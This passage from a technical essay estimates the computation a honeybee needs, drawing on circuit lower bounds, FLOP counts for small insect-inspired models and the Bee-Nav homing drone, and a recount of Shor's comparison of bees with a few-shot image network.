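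The result is about 13,000 times lower than Shor's central neuron-based estimate and 200 times lower than her low one. Even so, it isn't quite proved, because it relies on the assumption that the bee's behaviour depends on every reading, and a bee crossing a meadow may well ignore most of what its eyes register. To prove the assumption, an experimenter would have to find, for each facet and each moment, a scene in which changing that one reading changes what the bee does.

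Unlike a circuit, which processes every input every time, a program can skip inputs it doesn't need. A program checking whether any facet sees a bright lamp can stop at the first one that does, and needs all 10,000 readings only when there is no lamp. So the bound of a million operations a second applies to the worst case, and the average could be lower.

### Why nobody can prove much more

Recognising a flower surely takes more computation than reading the pixels, but this is hard to prove. A counting argument from 1949, recounted in *3.1n − o(n) Circuit Lower Bounds for Explicit Functions* (Li and Yang, 2021), shows that almost every function of n bits needs on the order of 2^n/n gates, because there are far more functions than small circuits. With 100 input bits this is about 1e28 gates. But the argument doesn't identify any of these functions. The proven bounds are tiny for explicit functions,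 meaning ones that someone can define and compute in a reasonable way.

The main technique is gate elimination. The prover fixes the inputs one at a time and shows that each step makes a certain number of gates redundant. If every step removes at least three gates and the function's output stays undetermined until almost all inputs are fixed, the circuit must have had about three gates per input. Research since 1965 has raised the bound from 2 gates per input to 3.1, which Li and Yang proved for affine dispersers, functions whose output stays undetermined even under many constraints on their inputs.

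That is apparently no longer the record. Yianni and Allahyar credit a 2026 preprint by Mishra and Santhanam with a lower bound of about 4 gates per input, while *Short Point Lists for CNFs and Stronger Constant-Depth Circuit Hardness* (2026) gives the preprint's bound as 3.5, perhaps from a different version. Either would be a large step by the field's standards but would not change the conclusion for bees. According to *Constructive Separations from Gate Elimination* (2026), nobody has proved that any explicit function in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check, needs even 10 gates per input. One formal version of gate elimination cannot prove a bound above 5 gates per input.

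The lower bound Yianni and Allahyar prove for 3-SAT is far below what most computer scientists believe the problem requires. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether any assignment of true and false satisfies a long list of logical conditions. The best known methods take exponential time in the worst case, and most computer scientists believe there are no fast ones. Yianni and Allahyar prove that, for one way of writing the problem down, it needs about 2.4 gates per input bit.

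If a bee's visual task were as hard as the hardest explicit function on record, the lower bound would therefore rise from a million operations a second to three or four million. But these theorems concern particular mathematical functions, and none applies to flower recognition. Proving a bound for that task would require an exact definition of which images count as flowers, which nobody has.

Taking the insect's reaction time into account doesn't yet solve this problem. A bee has to respond quickly, so its computation can't involve a very long chain of steps. Researchers have proved much stronger bounds for some kinds of shallow circuit, but those circuits are far more restricted than a brain or a computer. For general circuits whose depth grows only with the logarithm of the number of inputs, researchers still haven't proved that any explicit function needs more than a fixed number of gates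 per input.

### Tables in place of calculation

Experiments face a more basic difficulty, because a list can reproduce any finite record of behaviour. Howard's 14 bees made 560 unrewarded choices in all. A machine with 560 stored bits could replay them all without any input from the cards, so the record alone can't show that the bees calculated anything.

No physical memory could hold a table with an entry for every image a bee might see. Even if each of 10,000 eye facets registered only light or dark, there would be 2^10,000 possible images, a number with more than 3,000 digits. But we can't infer from this how much calculation must replace the table, because a designer can still use small tables for parts of the task.

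In a simplified version of the task of choosing the card with more shapes, each card has one to four dots on a grid of 64 squares. There are 679,120 possible cards and about 56 billion ways to show two with different numbers of dots side by side. A machine could choose using a table with one bit for each of those pairs, which would fill 7 gigabytes. If it instead looked up the number of dots on each card and compared the two, it would need a table of only 170 kilobytes. If it added up the dots, it would need no table, only 63 additions for each card and a comparison. All three designs make the same choices, so no experiment on the choices could tell them apart, yet their arithmetic ranges from none to 127 operations and their memory from almost nothing to gigabytes.

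A table of past cases cannot explain how bees generalise. Howard and MaBouDi both tested their bees on shapes the bees had never seen, and Zhang's bees followed green squares through a rearranged maze. Such a table would have had no entry for these tests. If there are too many possible cases to store, and the experimenter picks the test cases at random after the machine is finished, a machine that only looks up individual cases will have no stored answer for most of them.

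However, the reply establishes that the bee uses some regularity in what it sees, and using that regularity may take very little computation. In the dot task, the 170-kilobyte table handles pairs of cards that nobody has shown together. For the maze, "fly towards green" is a table with one entry, provided that something has already found the green square. MaBouDi's nine-neuron network also handled new cards, once it had their spatial frequency. If memory is limited, generalisation therefore rules out rote storage, but it doesn't set a minimum number of operations beyond those needed to read the inputs the regularity depends on.

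### Work done outside the head

A lower bound from behaviour applies to everything that helps produce the behaviour, some of which may be outside the brain. Many ants mark their routes with scent, and an ant that follows a trail doesn't have to remember the turns. If Ryabko and Reznikova had left the same maze in place, a scent trail on its floor could have held the 6 bits. Piccinini (2026) makes the general point in *Allocentric Navigation is Computationally Universal* that navigation demands less of an animal when it can store some of the information in its surroundings.

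Piccinini also proves that an idealised navigator with unlimited memory, moving among landmarks and changing their labels, could carry out any computation. A bee flying home uses only a small part of that power, and the theorem does not establish a minimum amount of computation that the bee needs, so it is not evidence that navigation is computationally demanding.

A bee's body also reduces the computation its brain has to do. Each facet of the eye points in a fixed direction, so the bee gets the direction of a light from which facet responds, without calculating it. A machine with the same eyes wouldn't need to calculate it either. One with an ordinary camera might have to correct for the lens first, but it would need that extra arithmetic only because of the camera, and the bee does nothing equivalent.

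## Upper bounds: the smallest models and robots that do the task

Behaviour gives only very small lower bounds on the compute an insect needs, so the more useful upper bounds have to come from machines that already do what the insect does. If a program matches the insect on a task, the compute it uses is an upper bound on what that task requires under those conditions, even if the program works nothing like a brain.

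The strength of this argument depends on how closely the model matches the animal. A model may be less accurate than the animal, or it may start from input that a programmer prepared, such as a ready-made label for each flower. In either case, its compute is an upper bound for an easier task, and the estimator has to work out which one. Nearly every model in this section has a mismatch of this kind.

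### From a network to FLOP/s

Most of these models are networks of artificial neurons, whose arithmetic is easy to count. Each connection has a stored weight and performs one multiply-accumulate, or two FLOP, per update. So

FLOP/s = 2 × connections × updates per second

A network with 1,000 connections that updates 100 times a second uses 200,000 FLOP/s. Each neuron also applies a threshold or some other simple function to the sum of its weighted inputs, but this adds little compute when neurons have many inputs.

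A network can have far more connections than stored weights. A convolutional network applies the same small filter to every part of an image, so one weight serves thousands of connections. One of the robot networks described below stores 868 weights but performs 3.4 million multiply-accumulates on each image. Estimating its compute from its file size would give a figure about 4,000 times too low.

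The update rate depends on how fast the task requires the animal to react. Where a model has no natural rate, the estimates here use 100 updates a second, the same rate as for the bee's eye in the lower bound. Simulations of spiking neurons usually advance in steps of about a millisecond, so they need ten times as much compute for the same number of connections. Skipping silent neurons can remove some of that extra compute, but these estimates ignore the reduction.

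### Counting, and telling same from different

The smallest model is the counting circuit that Vasas and Chittka described in *Insect-Inspired Sequential Inspection Strategy Enables an Artificial Network of Four Neurons to Estimate Numerosity* (2019). It relies on the way bees inspect a card, flying close to one shape after another. The network receives only a brightness signal that changes each time the simulated bee passes a shape, and its four neurons accumulate those changes. Even if every neuron received the signal and the output of all four neurons, there would be only 20 connections. At two FLOP per connection and 100 updates a second, the circuit would need 4,000 FLOP/s.

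This is enough compute for tallying, whether or not the bees really count, but it doesn't include the compute for flying. To get the right total, the bee has to visit each shape once and recognise when it has finished, which probably takes far more computation than the tally.

A simple neural network can also learn to tell same from different, which looks like a harder task. In 2001 Giurfa and colleagues showed honeybees a sample at the entrance to a Y-shaped maze and rewarded them for choosing the arm marked with the same stimulus. Bees that learned the rule with colours then applied it to black-and-white gratings. *Abstract concept learning in a simple neural network inspired by the insect brain* (Cope and colleagues, 2018) reproduces this behaviour with a model of the mushroom body, the insect brain's main learning centre. The model's Kenyon cells, the principal neurons of the mushroom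 body, respond less strongly to a stimulus they have just responded to, so a repeated stimulus produces less total activity than a new one. The model learns to approach when the total is low if "same" is rewarded, or when it is high if "different" is rewarded. The total doesn't depend on which stimulus is shown, so the rule also works for stimuli the model wasn't trained on.

The model fitted the learning rates and final scores of real bees, and the same circuit also learned several other simple and complex tasks. However, the model receives its stimuli as distinct patterns of neural activity, while a real bee has to extract a stable pattern from a grating it sees from a different angle each time. If we assume 5,000 Kenyon cells, each with ten inputs and one output, a circuit of this kind would have 55,000 connections and use about 1e7 FLOP/s.

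### Recognising patterns in flight

One recent model does start from pixels. *A neuromorphic model of active vision* (MaBouDi and colleagues, 2025) builds on the team's earlier study of bumblebees choosing between a plus sign and a multiplication sign, the same cross turned 45 degrees. The bees flew close and scanned part of the pattern before deciding. In the model, a simulated eye of 75 by 75 pixels moves across the pattern at 0.1 metres a second, the real bees' average speed, and takes five overlapping snapshots.

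The snapshots pass through layers of 625, 250 and 50 neurons, which represent successive stages of the bee's visual system. Delays in the connections make the signals from all five snapshots reach the last layer at the same time, so a neuron there can respond to, for example, a horizontal bar moving upwards. The neurons developed these preferences without any reward, as the network adjusted itself to 50,000 moving image patches from 100 pictures of flowers and natural scenes. A simplified mushroom body then learns from reward and punishment which pattern to choose.

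After 100 exposures to each pattern, simulated bees that scanned only the lower half chose correctly at least 96% of the time. When they scanned the whole pattern, accuracy fell to 60–63%, which is worse than real bees. Accuracy was about 60% when they held still and 70% when they scanned three times as fast. Performance depends heavily on where the bee looks and how it moves. The modellers set both based on observations of real bees, so the model leaves out the compute a bee needs to make those decisions.

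If each pixel feeds one neuron in the next layer, the visual part has about 165,000 connections, nearly all between the layers of 625 and 250 neurons. Running it on all five snapshots in a scan takes 1.6 million FLOP, so one scan a second needs less than 2 million FLOP/s. But the model uses spiking neurons, and updating every connection each millisecond would take 300 million FLOP/s. The mushroom body adds up to 51,000 connections for every thousand Kenyon cells. Some of the visual part may be unnecessary, since a version with 36 neurons in the last layer instead of 50 still performed above chance.

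Delahunt and Kutz (2019), in *Putting a Bug in ML*, modelled the system with which a hawkmoth learns smells and used it to classify handwritten digits, presented as if they were odours. With one to ten examples of each digit, the model outperformed several standard machine-learning methods, including nearest-neighbour matching and ordinary neural networks. No insect performs this task, so there is no animal score to match, and the result doesn't bound the compute for anything in the honeybee specification. It does make it more plausible that a small circuit could meet the specification's learning requirement, which allows 20 to 30 visits for a new pattern.

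### Keeping track of the way home

After visiting several flowers, a bee can fly straight back to its hive because it sums its own movements, a process called path integration. A robot can do the same by multiplying the distance it has just covered by the cosine and sine of its heading and adding the results to two running totals. If the cosine and sine take 20 FLOP each, an update takes fewer than 50 FLOP, and 100 updates a second take less than 5,000 FLOP/s.

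In *An anatomically constrained model for path integration in the bee brain*, Stone and colleagues (2017) worked out how neurons might perform path integration. They found cells in a nocturnal tropical bee that respond to the polarisation of skylight, which gives a compass direction, and others that respond to optic flow, the apparent motion of the surroundings, which gives speed. In their model, further cells accumulate the distance travelled in each of eight directions, and the circuit compares this record with the current heading to determine which way to turn. The model has about a hundred neurons. Even if every neuron were connected to every other, it would need only about 2 million FLOP/s.

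A flying robot built by Stankiewicz and Webb provides evidence that such a circuit works outside a simulation. Ou, Hagenaars and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient robot navigation inspired by honeybee learning flights*, cite its error as 1.5 metres after 100 metres of flight. Figures for bees are much rougher. When nestmates' dances sent honeybees to a feeder 2,300 metres away, the bees most often began searching about 200 metres from it, which Ou and colleagues take as an indication of their accuracy. That is almost 9 metres per 100, although part of the error may lie in the dance. The robot therefore seems at least as accurate as the bee, which makes 2 million FLOP/s a fairly convincing upper bound for the summing. The robot got its heading from a magnetic compass, and measuring speed from optic flow takes additional compute.

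Ants also remember what a route looks like. *Using an insect mushroom body circuit to encode route memory in complex natural environments* (Ardin et al., 2016) models this with a 360-pixel view of the surroundings, 20,000 Kenyon cells that each sample ten pixels, and one output neuron. As the simulated ant walks its route, the model weakens the output connections of the active Kenyon cells, so a familiar view later produces little output. To retrace the route, the ant turns on the spot and walks in the direction that looks most familiar. Ardin and colleagues estimated that an ant's mushroom body could store hundreds of images in this way.

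The circuit has 220,000 connections, so judging one view takes 440,000 FLOP. An ant that compared 60 directions once a second would need 2.6e7 FLOP/s, or about 1e9 FLOP/s if the simulation took 50 one-millisecond steps over each view. The memory for the route is much smaller than the circuit. If each output connection is either weakened or not, 20,000 bits (2.5 kilobytes) are enough.

### Bee-Nav

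The most complete test so far is Bee-Nav, the drone that Ou and colleagues built. Honeybees make one or more short flights around the hive before they start to forage. The drone similarly flies widening loops around its take-off point, up to 2.5 metres away in a small arena and 6.3 metres in larger outdoor areas, and takes panoramic pictures. Path integration estimates the direction and distance home for each picture, and a small neural network learns to produce the same estimate from the picture alone.

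After that the drone can fly far beyond the area it has learned. It returns by path integration, usually missing its starting point, and then switches to the network. It takes a picture, turns in the direction the network gives, moves forward about 13% of the estimated distance plus a fixed minimum step, and repeats this until it is home. Because the fraction is small, a single bad estimate does little harm.

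Ou and colleagues used a compact network of 3.4 kilobytes and an "attention" network of 42.3 kilobytes, which gives more weight to informative parts of the picture. The layer sizes in their supplement determine the number of operations in the compact network, because each weight is used once at every position in a layer's output.

| Layer of the compact network | Stored weights | Output positions | Multiply-accumulates |
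|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 152 | 21,600 | 3,283,200 |
| 2 | 102 | 1,356 | 138,312 |
| 3 | 578 | 26 | 15,028 |
| 4 | 6 | 7 | 42 |
| Output | 30 | 1 | 30 |
| **Total** | **868** | | **3,436,612** |

That is 6.9 million FLOP per picture, 96% of it in the first layer, where the picture is still large. By the same count, the attention network needs 30.9 million multiply-accumulates, or 62 million FLOP. At one picture a second, the two networks need about 7e6 and 6e7 FLOP/s. In the *Peer Review File* published with the article, Ou and colleagues report that the attention network takes 300 milliseconds per picture on the drone's Raspberry Pi (about $35). This limits it to about three pictures a second, or 2e8 FLOP/s.

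### How well the drone gets home

In an indoor arena of 10 by 10 metres, the drone ended within half a metre of home on all 48 homing flights. It succeeded on all 17 complete trips of 30 to 110 metres, in three indoor settings and on a tennis court surrounded by trees. The hardest site was an open field of 400 by 500 metres, where the drone returned from four of five trips in light wind and two of four in strong wind. A further trip of about 600 metres succeeded, making seven out of ten, the 70% that Ou and colleagues report.

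Strong wind forced the drone to tilt by up to 30 degrees, which bent the horizon in its pictures and shifted the landmarks. A correction program removed some of the distortion. MAVLab's own account, *Honeybees teach drones how to navigate*, lists the tilt as a key reason for the failures, and the article adds sun glare. One referee pointed out that in the failed flights shown at that stage of the review, path integration had brought the drone back to the learned area, but the network then failed to find home from there.

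The compact network was not good enough for the field. On 26 test pictures taken there, many of its direction errors exceeded 90 degrees, which would send the drone away from home, while most of the attention network's errors were below 50 degrees. Moving to the field therefore required a network that uses nine times the resources. The field also had no nearby landmarks, so the experimenters laid some objects on the ground to help even the attention network.

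The honeybee specification requires a safe return from at least 95% of trips, each 1 km out and 1 km back. Seventeen successes in a row are encouraging, but a drone with a true success rate of 84% would have a one in twenty chance of achieving them. To rule out a rate below 95% with the same confidence, the experimenters would need 59 trips without a failure. The distances were also too short, since the 600-metre trip was so winding that the straight flight home was only 150 metres.

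Longer trips require a larger learned area because path-integration errors grow with distance. In simulation, the drone had to learn 3.84% of the total flight area to correct for its errors. With errors like those of Stankiewicz and Webb's robot, which has a compass, it had to learn 0.24%, and with a rough model of honeybee errors, 3.4%. If a bee's error grows in proportion to distance, it will be off by nearly 90 metres after 1 km. It would then need to recognise its surroundings over an area about 80 times as large as the 10-metre circle that the drone learned for its longest trip. The network may not have to grow in proportion to that area, because in simulated forests it often worked beyond the area it had learned, in some of them from two and a half times the distance. Ou and colleagues leave open how large it would have to be.

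The referees' main complaints bear directly on the bound. One referee objected that the network learned on a laptop, a detail that was hard to find in the methods. Ou and colleagues then repeated the arena tests with learning on board, both during and after the learning flight, and every flight still reached home. Another referee's complaint still largely holds. That referee was uneasy that so much depended on path integration bringing the drone close to home, and called the description of where the visual part would work "somewhat underwhelming".

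An upper bound can depend heavily on which programs are available. Ou and colleagues also tried storing all 147 pictures from a simulated learning flight and comparing the current view, rotated through 360 degrees, with every one of them. This method did about as well as the attention network inside the learned area and worse outside it. At the network's picture size and with one-degree rotations, it takes about 1e11 FLOP per step, roughly 1,800 times as much as the network, so the upper bound would have been higher by that factor if this had been the only working method.

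### What the network sizes leave out

To get home, the drone needs image processing as well as its network. Its camera looks into a curved mirror and records a ring-shaped image, which a program unrolls into a panorama with just over a million colour values. If the program blends four neighbouring pixels for each value, it uses about 7 million FLOP per image, slightly more than the compact network. A bee wouldn't need this step because it has no camera to correct for.

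The picture also takes up memory. Ou and colleagues estimate that a conventional map of the same hall occupies 600 megabytes, about 4,500 times as much as their attention network and its input picture together. The 90 kilobytes they allow for the picture must be the size of a compressed file, since its million values take at least a megabyte once loaded into the network. Counting the uncompressed picture lowers the ratio to about 550. It also means that the drone uses most of its homing memory to process the current view and very little to remember home.

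The drone measures its speed with a 0.6-gram chip that calculates optic flow in its own circuits, so the network figures exclude this work. If such a chip compared successive images of 35 by 35 pixels at 81 offsets, 100 times a second, it would perform about 2e7 operations a second, nearly three times as many as the compact network at one picture a second. The chip gives only a single direction and speed for everything below the drone, and it does badly over plain floors. More accurate methods track many points at once and need a far more powerful processor.

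Flight control runs on a separate small computer. Its most demanding job is probably the Kalman filter, which combines readings from several sensors into one estimate of position, speed and tilt. With about two dozen variables, each update requires multiplying 24-by-24 matrices, and each multiplication takes about 28,000 FLOP. Two such multiplications 100 times a second take about 6 million FLOP/s, which rounds up to 1e7 FLOP/s to include controlling the rotors. A bee's flapping flight may well be harder to stabilise than a four-rotor drone's, and simulated fly bodies are a better guide to the compute it needs.

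With these items included, homing takes roughly 4e7 FLOP/s with the compact network and 1e8 with the attention network. The compact network itself accounts for only about a sixth of the 4e7.

Learning, which counts as running compute for a bee, takes much more computation. In the laptop version, the program turned each of about 36 pictures into 720 variants by rotating it and changing its brightness. A training step takes about three times as much compute as running the network, so the attention network needed around 5e12 FLOP to learn one place. That is as much as it uses in 21 hours of homing at one picture a second. Spread over the ten minutes that the laptop took, this is 8e9 FLOP/s, far more than everything else on the drone. The version that learned on board used one fifth as many rotations and no brightness changes when it trained after landing. The drone still got home, so much of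 this compute is avoidable.

The hardware's peak speed gives a cruder bound that doesn't depend on these guesses. In the arena, both networks learned and ran entirely on the Raspberry Pi, which can perform at most around 5e10 FLOP/s. The flight controller adds no more than about 1e9. Excluding the optic-flow chip, 5e10 FLOP/s is therefore enough to learn a small indoor area and find home within it, however inefficient the software may be.

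### Bounds for single tasks

The table gives the compute for each model at the update rates used above. Memory is calculated at four bytes per connection, or per stored weight in the convolutional networks. The Bee-Nav rows include image processing, optic flow and flight control.

| Task | Model | Memory | FLOP/s | Left out or supplied by hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tallying a few shapes | Vasas and Chittka | Under 100 bytes | 4e3 | Finding the shapes and flying past each one once |
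| Same or different | Cope and colleagues, at an assumed size | 220 kB | 1e7 | Vision and smell |
| Telling two patterns apart | MaBouDi and colleagues | 660 kB | 2e6 to 3e8 | Mushroom body; choosing where to scan; flight |
| Path integration | Stone and colleagues | At most 40 kB | 2e6 | Measuring heading and speed |
| Following a familiar route | Ardin and colleagues | 880 kB | 3e7 to 1e9 | Forming the image; walking |
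| Homing near distinct landmarks | Ou and colleagues, compact | 3.4 kB, plus 1 MB for the picture | 4e7 | Learning; landing |
| Homing in an open field, 70% success | Ou and colleagues, attention | 42.3 kB, plus 1 MB for the picture | 1e8 | Learning; landing; landmarks added by hand |

The two homing entries are the only ones that cover every step from raw sensor readings to movement, so they are the easiest to compare with an animal. The compute needed for the others depends mainly on how much of the task the modeller included. Tallying needs little compute because the model begins after the bee has found the shapes. Route following appears to need a lot mostly because the simulation uses millisecond steps, which the task itself may not require.

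### Models built for one task

The main objection to all these figures is that each modeller chose one task and then adjusted a model until it worked. A bee uses the same brain for everything it does, including tasks that no bee has met before. A specialised program could need far less compute than a more general system.

Tests outside the original conditions give some idea of how serious this is. The pattern-recognition model did better than one might expect. After training on six pairs of gratings, it chose the right orientation in a new pair and, less reliably, in single bars. It also learned to pick a particular human face and still chose it over new faces. It could not tell the two training faces apart when they were upside down, but this may be a point in its favour, since Dyer and colleagues reported in 2005 that honeybees also score much lower when the faces are inverted.

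The model clearly falls short of bees in combining the parts of a pattern. Bees can learn patterns made of four quarters, each with lines in a different direction, and recognise them by the arrangement, but the model failed to tell such patterns apart. Its compute is therefore an upper bound only for distinguishing edges and simple shapes, and the extra compute needed to handle arrangements is unknown. It might be small, for example if a bee scans the quarters in turn and remembers their order, but nobody has shown this with the model.

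The smallest network that can find its way home depends on the surroundings. Gattaux and colleagues built a robot with a mushroom-body circuit of only 9 kilobytes, which found its way home outdoors from up to 18 metres away. When Ou and colleagues recreated the method in simulation, it worked in an open landscape with simple shapes around the horizon but often got stuck in a forest, even with ten times as many Kenyon cells. The compact Bee-Nav network worked in both simulated landscapes but failed in the real field. The attention network also found its way home in five more simulated environments, indoors and outdoors, after learning each one separately. All of its failures there began outside the learned area, where obstacles blocked the view.

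Ou and colleagues also retrained their networks to read handwritten digits, a job for which nobody had designed them.

| Network | Size | Digits read correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom-body circuit | 5,000 Kenyon cells | 47% |
| Mushroom-body circuit | 20,000 Kenyon cells | 52% |
| Compact | 3.4 kB | 80% |
| Attention | 42.3 kB | 96% |

The designs that did best at homing in varied surroundings also did best on the digits, which suggests that the attention network is useful for more than finding one landing pad. The result is weaker evidence about few-shot learning, because the compact and attention networks each trained for five passes over the full set of tens of thousands of digit images. By contrast, Delahunt and Kutz's moth circuit learned from ten or fewer examples of each digit, and a bee needs at most a few dozen visits to learn a pattern.

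The objection is therefore strongest against the smallest figures. When experimenters made the conditions more varied, the task sometimes required more compute, as with the ninefold increase from the compact to the attention network, and sometimes the model couldn't do the task at all. The attention network still uses less than 1e8 FLOP/s, but a failure leaves no upper bound for that task until somebody builds a model that succeeds. Bee-Nav also handles only one home location, and its designers start each phase of the flight by a fixed rule. A bee has to choose between feeding, exploring and going home, and none of the single-task figures include the compute needed for that choice.

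## Testing insects and machine-learning models on the same task

Biologists test bees, and machine-learning researchers test networks, on few-shot classification, which means sorting new images into categories after seeing only a few examples of each. An estimator can therefore look for a network that scores about as well as a bee and count its arithmetic operations. Shor (2021) made such a comparison in *How Does Bee Learning Compare with Machine Learning?* and concluded that a bee uses about a thousand times as much compute as the network. She set out every step and acknowledged the weak ones, so others can redo the calculation, and doing so changes some of the numbers a lot.

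Shor chose picture sorting partly because she thought it was neither too natural nor too unnatural for bees. Bees' scores on a task that evolution has prepared them for may reflect inherited knowledge more than learning, while a bee's brain may be as inefficient at a very unnatural task as a human brain is at arithmetic. She admitted that her main reason was practical, since both fields had published scores for sorting pictures. She rejected one experiment, in which bees sorted abstract figures by symmetry with about 85% accuracy, because the task was too easy. Another, in which bees learned to tell Monet's paintings from Picasso's, was a strong candidate, but its images were less like those used in machine-learning research.

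### The bees' test

Shor took the bees' score from an experiment that Shaowu Zhang's group published in 2004. The maze had three chambers in a row. In the first, a bee saw a sample picture, a printed disc 18 centimetres across with a small hole in it. It flew through the hole into the second chamber, where it could see four more pictures through a transparent wall, at the far end of the third chamber. A box of sugar solution was behind the picture that matched the sample. To reach the sugar, the bee had to land on a tube in the middle of the picture and crawl through. The experimenters counted the first tube it landed on as its choice.

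The pictures came in four categories: star-shaped flowers, circular flowers, plant stems and landscapes. During training, the correct picture was identical to the sample. Every ten minutes, after about two rewarded visits per bee, the experimenters changed the sample and shuffled the four pictures, so a bee that returned to the same place would often be wrong. Testing began after about 80 rewarded visits per bee. Over 1,132 visits, 19 bees chose the matching picture 60% of the time, compared with 25% expected from guessing.

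The bees then took two kinds of transfer test. In the first, they had to find an exact match among new pictures, and they scored 61% and 62% on two sets. In the second, none of the four choices was identical to the sample, and the correct one belonged to the same category. The bees chose it about 60% of the time, although nobody had trained them to match by category. One set of pictures in this test was new to them. They also matched coloured samples to grey versions of the pictures.

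The controls were fairly thorough. When all five pictures were the same, the bees chose at random, so they were not finding the sugar by smell. In a separate Y-shaped maze, they learned to tell apart two pictures from the same category with 63% to 78% accuracy, so they were not grouping pictures only because they couldn't see any difference.

The experimenters could not establish which features the bees used. Every landscape had a horizon, the circular flowers were roughly symmetrical in all directions, and some categories differed in spatial frequency. A machine with simple detectors for horizons and circles might therefore pass the test with very little compute. A network that can classify almost any object probably does more than this task requires, so its compute is a loose upper bound.

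### The network's test

Shor based the machine's side of the comparison on CIFAR-FS, an image set that Bertinetto, Henriques and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Meta-learning with differentiable closed-form solvers*. It consists of small colour photographs (32 by 32 pixels) of a hundred kinds of object. In the usual test, called five-way one-shot classification, a network gets one labelled example from each of five classes that were not in its training data, then has to assign a new image to one of the five.

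The bees' category test is very similar, but the roles are arranged differently. The four pictures at the end of the maze serve as the labelled examples, with their positions as the labels, and the sample is the image to classify. In these terms, the bees did four-way one-shot classification.

The network came from *Meta-Learning with Differentiable Convex Optimization* (Lee, Maji and colleagues, 2019). Its convolutional part turns each image into a list of numbers, called features, and a simple classifier uses them to separate the classes. Training runs thousands of small classification tests and adjusts the convolutional part until the features work well for new classes. On CIFAR-FS, the network trained on 64 classes of 600 images each and correctly classified 72.0% of images from the 20 test classes. Also training on the 16 classes that researchers normally reserve for tuning raised this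 to 72.8%, the figure Shor used.

She chose CIFAR-FS for its low resolution. She estimated that a bee's eye has a resolution of about 100 by 100 pixels and, from the dimensions of the maze, that each picture covered only about 20 by 20 of those pixels when the bee made its choice. The true resolution may be even lower, since one eye has 5,000 facets, about half the 10,000 pixels she assumed. She suspected that coarse vision explained most of the bees' mistakes, because they did no better at finding an identical picture than at finding one from the same category.

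The bees chose from four options and the network from five, which makes the network's task harder. To correct for this, Shor imagined a classifier with a separate yes-or-no detector for each option, all with the same error rate, and estimated that the bees would have scored about 55% with five options instead of 60%. This estimate is reasonable. If each detector is wrong 21% of the time, and the bee picks at random among the options its detectors accept, or among all of them if they accept none, it will be right 60% of the time with four options and 54% with five. If the bee instead either knows the answer or guesses, the five-option score is 57%. If it has to win a separate contest against each wrong option, the score is 51%. The corrected figure is in the fifties on any of these assumptions, well below the network's 72%.

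The network and the bees were tested on different pictures, so this doesn't prove that the network's vision is better than a bee's. Shor thought the bees' pictures were probably a little harder, since two of the four categories were flowers.

### How the thousand came about

For the bee, Shor started from her central neuron-based figure for the whole brain, 1.3e10 FLOP/s. She took a third of it, about 4e9, because the mushroom bodies, which she thought did most of the work, contain about a third of the brain's neurons. She then needed the time a bee takes to choose, which the experimenters had not reported. Tests lasted ten minutes, with about ten bees making two visits each, so one visit took up about 30 seconds. Some of that time passed between visits, and more of it went on flying through the maze. She settled "somewhat arbitrarily" on five seconds for the choice itself, which gives

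4e9 FLOP/s × 5 s = 2e10 FLOP per choice

For the network, she started from ResNet-18, a well-known image classifier that by her source needs 5e8 FLOP for an image of 112 by 112 pixels. Lee and colleagues used a ResNet-12, which has 12 layers instead of 18, on images of 32 by 32. She assumed that compute is proportional to the number of layers and the number of pixels:

5e8 × (12/18) × (32/112)² ≈ 2e7 FLOP per image

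(Her formula as printed has 122 in place of 112, which hardly changes the result.) Dividing 2e10 by 2e7 gives the ratio of 1,000.

### Recounting the network's layers

Shor wrote that counting directly from the network's description would probably be more accurate, but that she didn't know how to do it. Neither she nor Lee and colleagues published such a count, so the one below is a new calculation from the published layer sizes.

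The network has four blocks of three layers each. Every layer uses 3-by-3 filters, and a pooling step after each block halves the image's height and width. The layers have 64 filters each in the first block, 160 in the second, 320 in the third and 640 in the fourth. In the second layer of the first block, each output value combines 3 × 3 pixels from 64 feature maps, which takes 576 multiply-accumulates. With 64 filters and 1,024 positions, that layer needs 576 × 64 × 1,024, or about 38 million, multiply-accumulates, which is more than Shor's figure for the entire network.

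| Block | Filters per layer | Image size | Multiply-accumulates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 32 × 32 | 77,266,944 |
| 2 | 160 | 16 × 16 | 141,557,760 |
| 3 | 320 | 8 × 8 | 147,456,000 |
| 4 | 640 | 4 × 4 | 147,456,000 |
| **Total** | | | **513,736,704** |

At two FLOP for each multiply-accumulate, one image takes 1.03e9 FLOP, about 50 times Shor's estimate. Networks of this type usually have shortcut connections around each block, which would add less than 2% to the FLOP count. With those included, the same layer sizes imply 12.4 million stored weights. *Rethinking Generalization in Few-Shot Classification* (2022) lists the same number for ResNet-12, which is good evidence that the FLOP count describes the right network.

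The scaling from ResNet-18 went wrong mainly because ResNet-18 reduces the image to a quarter of its height and width before the main blocks begin. For a 32 by 32 image, its first block would work on only 64 positions (8 by 8), while the network that Lee and colleagues used works on all 1,024 pixels. The units were also a problem, because the 5e8 in Shor's source almost certainly referred to multiply-accumulates, and the number of FLOP was twice as high. A count of ResNet-18's layers gives about 4.8e8 multiply-accumulates for a 112 by 112 image.

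With the corrected figure, the ratio between bee and network falls from 1,000 to about 20. Shor counted one image per choice, assuming the network had already processed the examples. But a bee facing a new arrangement has to look at the sample and four candidates. A network doing the same would process five images, which takes 5.1e9 FLOP and lowers the ratio to about 4. If the arrangement stayed up for a second visit, the network could reuse some of its stored features, so the fair number of images is between one and five.

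### The bee's side is a neuron count

A ratio of 4 or 20 is much smaller than the uncertainty in the bee's figure. Apart from the guess about time, the 2e10 FLOP per choice comes from the neuron-based estimate, not from the bees' behaviour in the maze. Across the range of that estimate, a third of the brain would use between 3e8 and 2e12 FLOP in five seconds. That is from less than a tenth of the network's 5.1e9 FLOP to more than 300 times as much, so we can't tell from this comparison whether the bee or the network needs less compute.

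It is also unclear how much of the bee's brain to count. The bee's figure covers only the mushroom bodies, which leaves out the early stages of vision in the optic lobes, while the network's figure includes all of its image processing. Counting the whole brain would triple the bee's figure. But a bee choosing between pictures may use only a small part of its mushroom bodies.

Shor tried to allow for this second possibility by using Carlsmith's guess that image classification takes up between 0.3% and 10% of the human visual cortex. She found that even his lowest estimates left the bee about ten times less efficient than the network. But 0.3% of 2e10 is 6e7, which is only three times her figure for the network and far below the recounted figure. With five images per choice, the network would use about 85 times as much compute as the bee at 0.3%, and two and a half times as much at 10%. The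 recount can therefore reverse her conclusion, but this depends on a percentage that nobody has measured in any insect.

### What the maze shows without the neurons

A behaviour-based estimate can use the same experiment and leave the bee's brain out altogether. The upper bound is then the compute of a network that matches the bee's accuracy in the time the bee takes:

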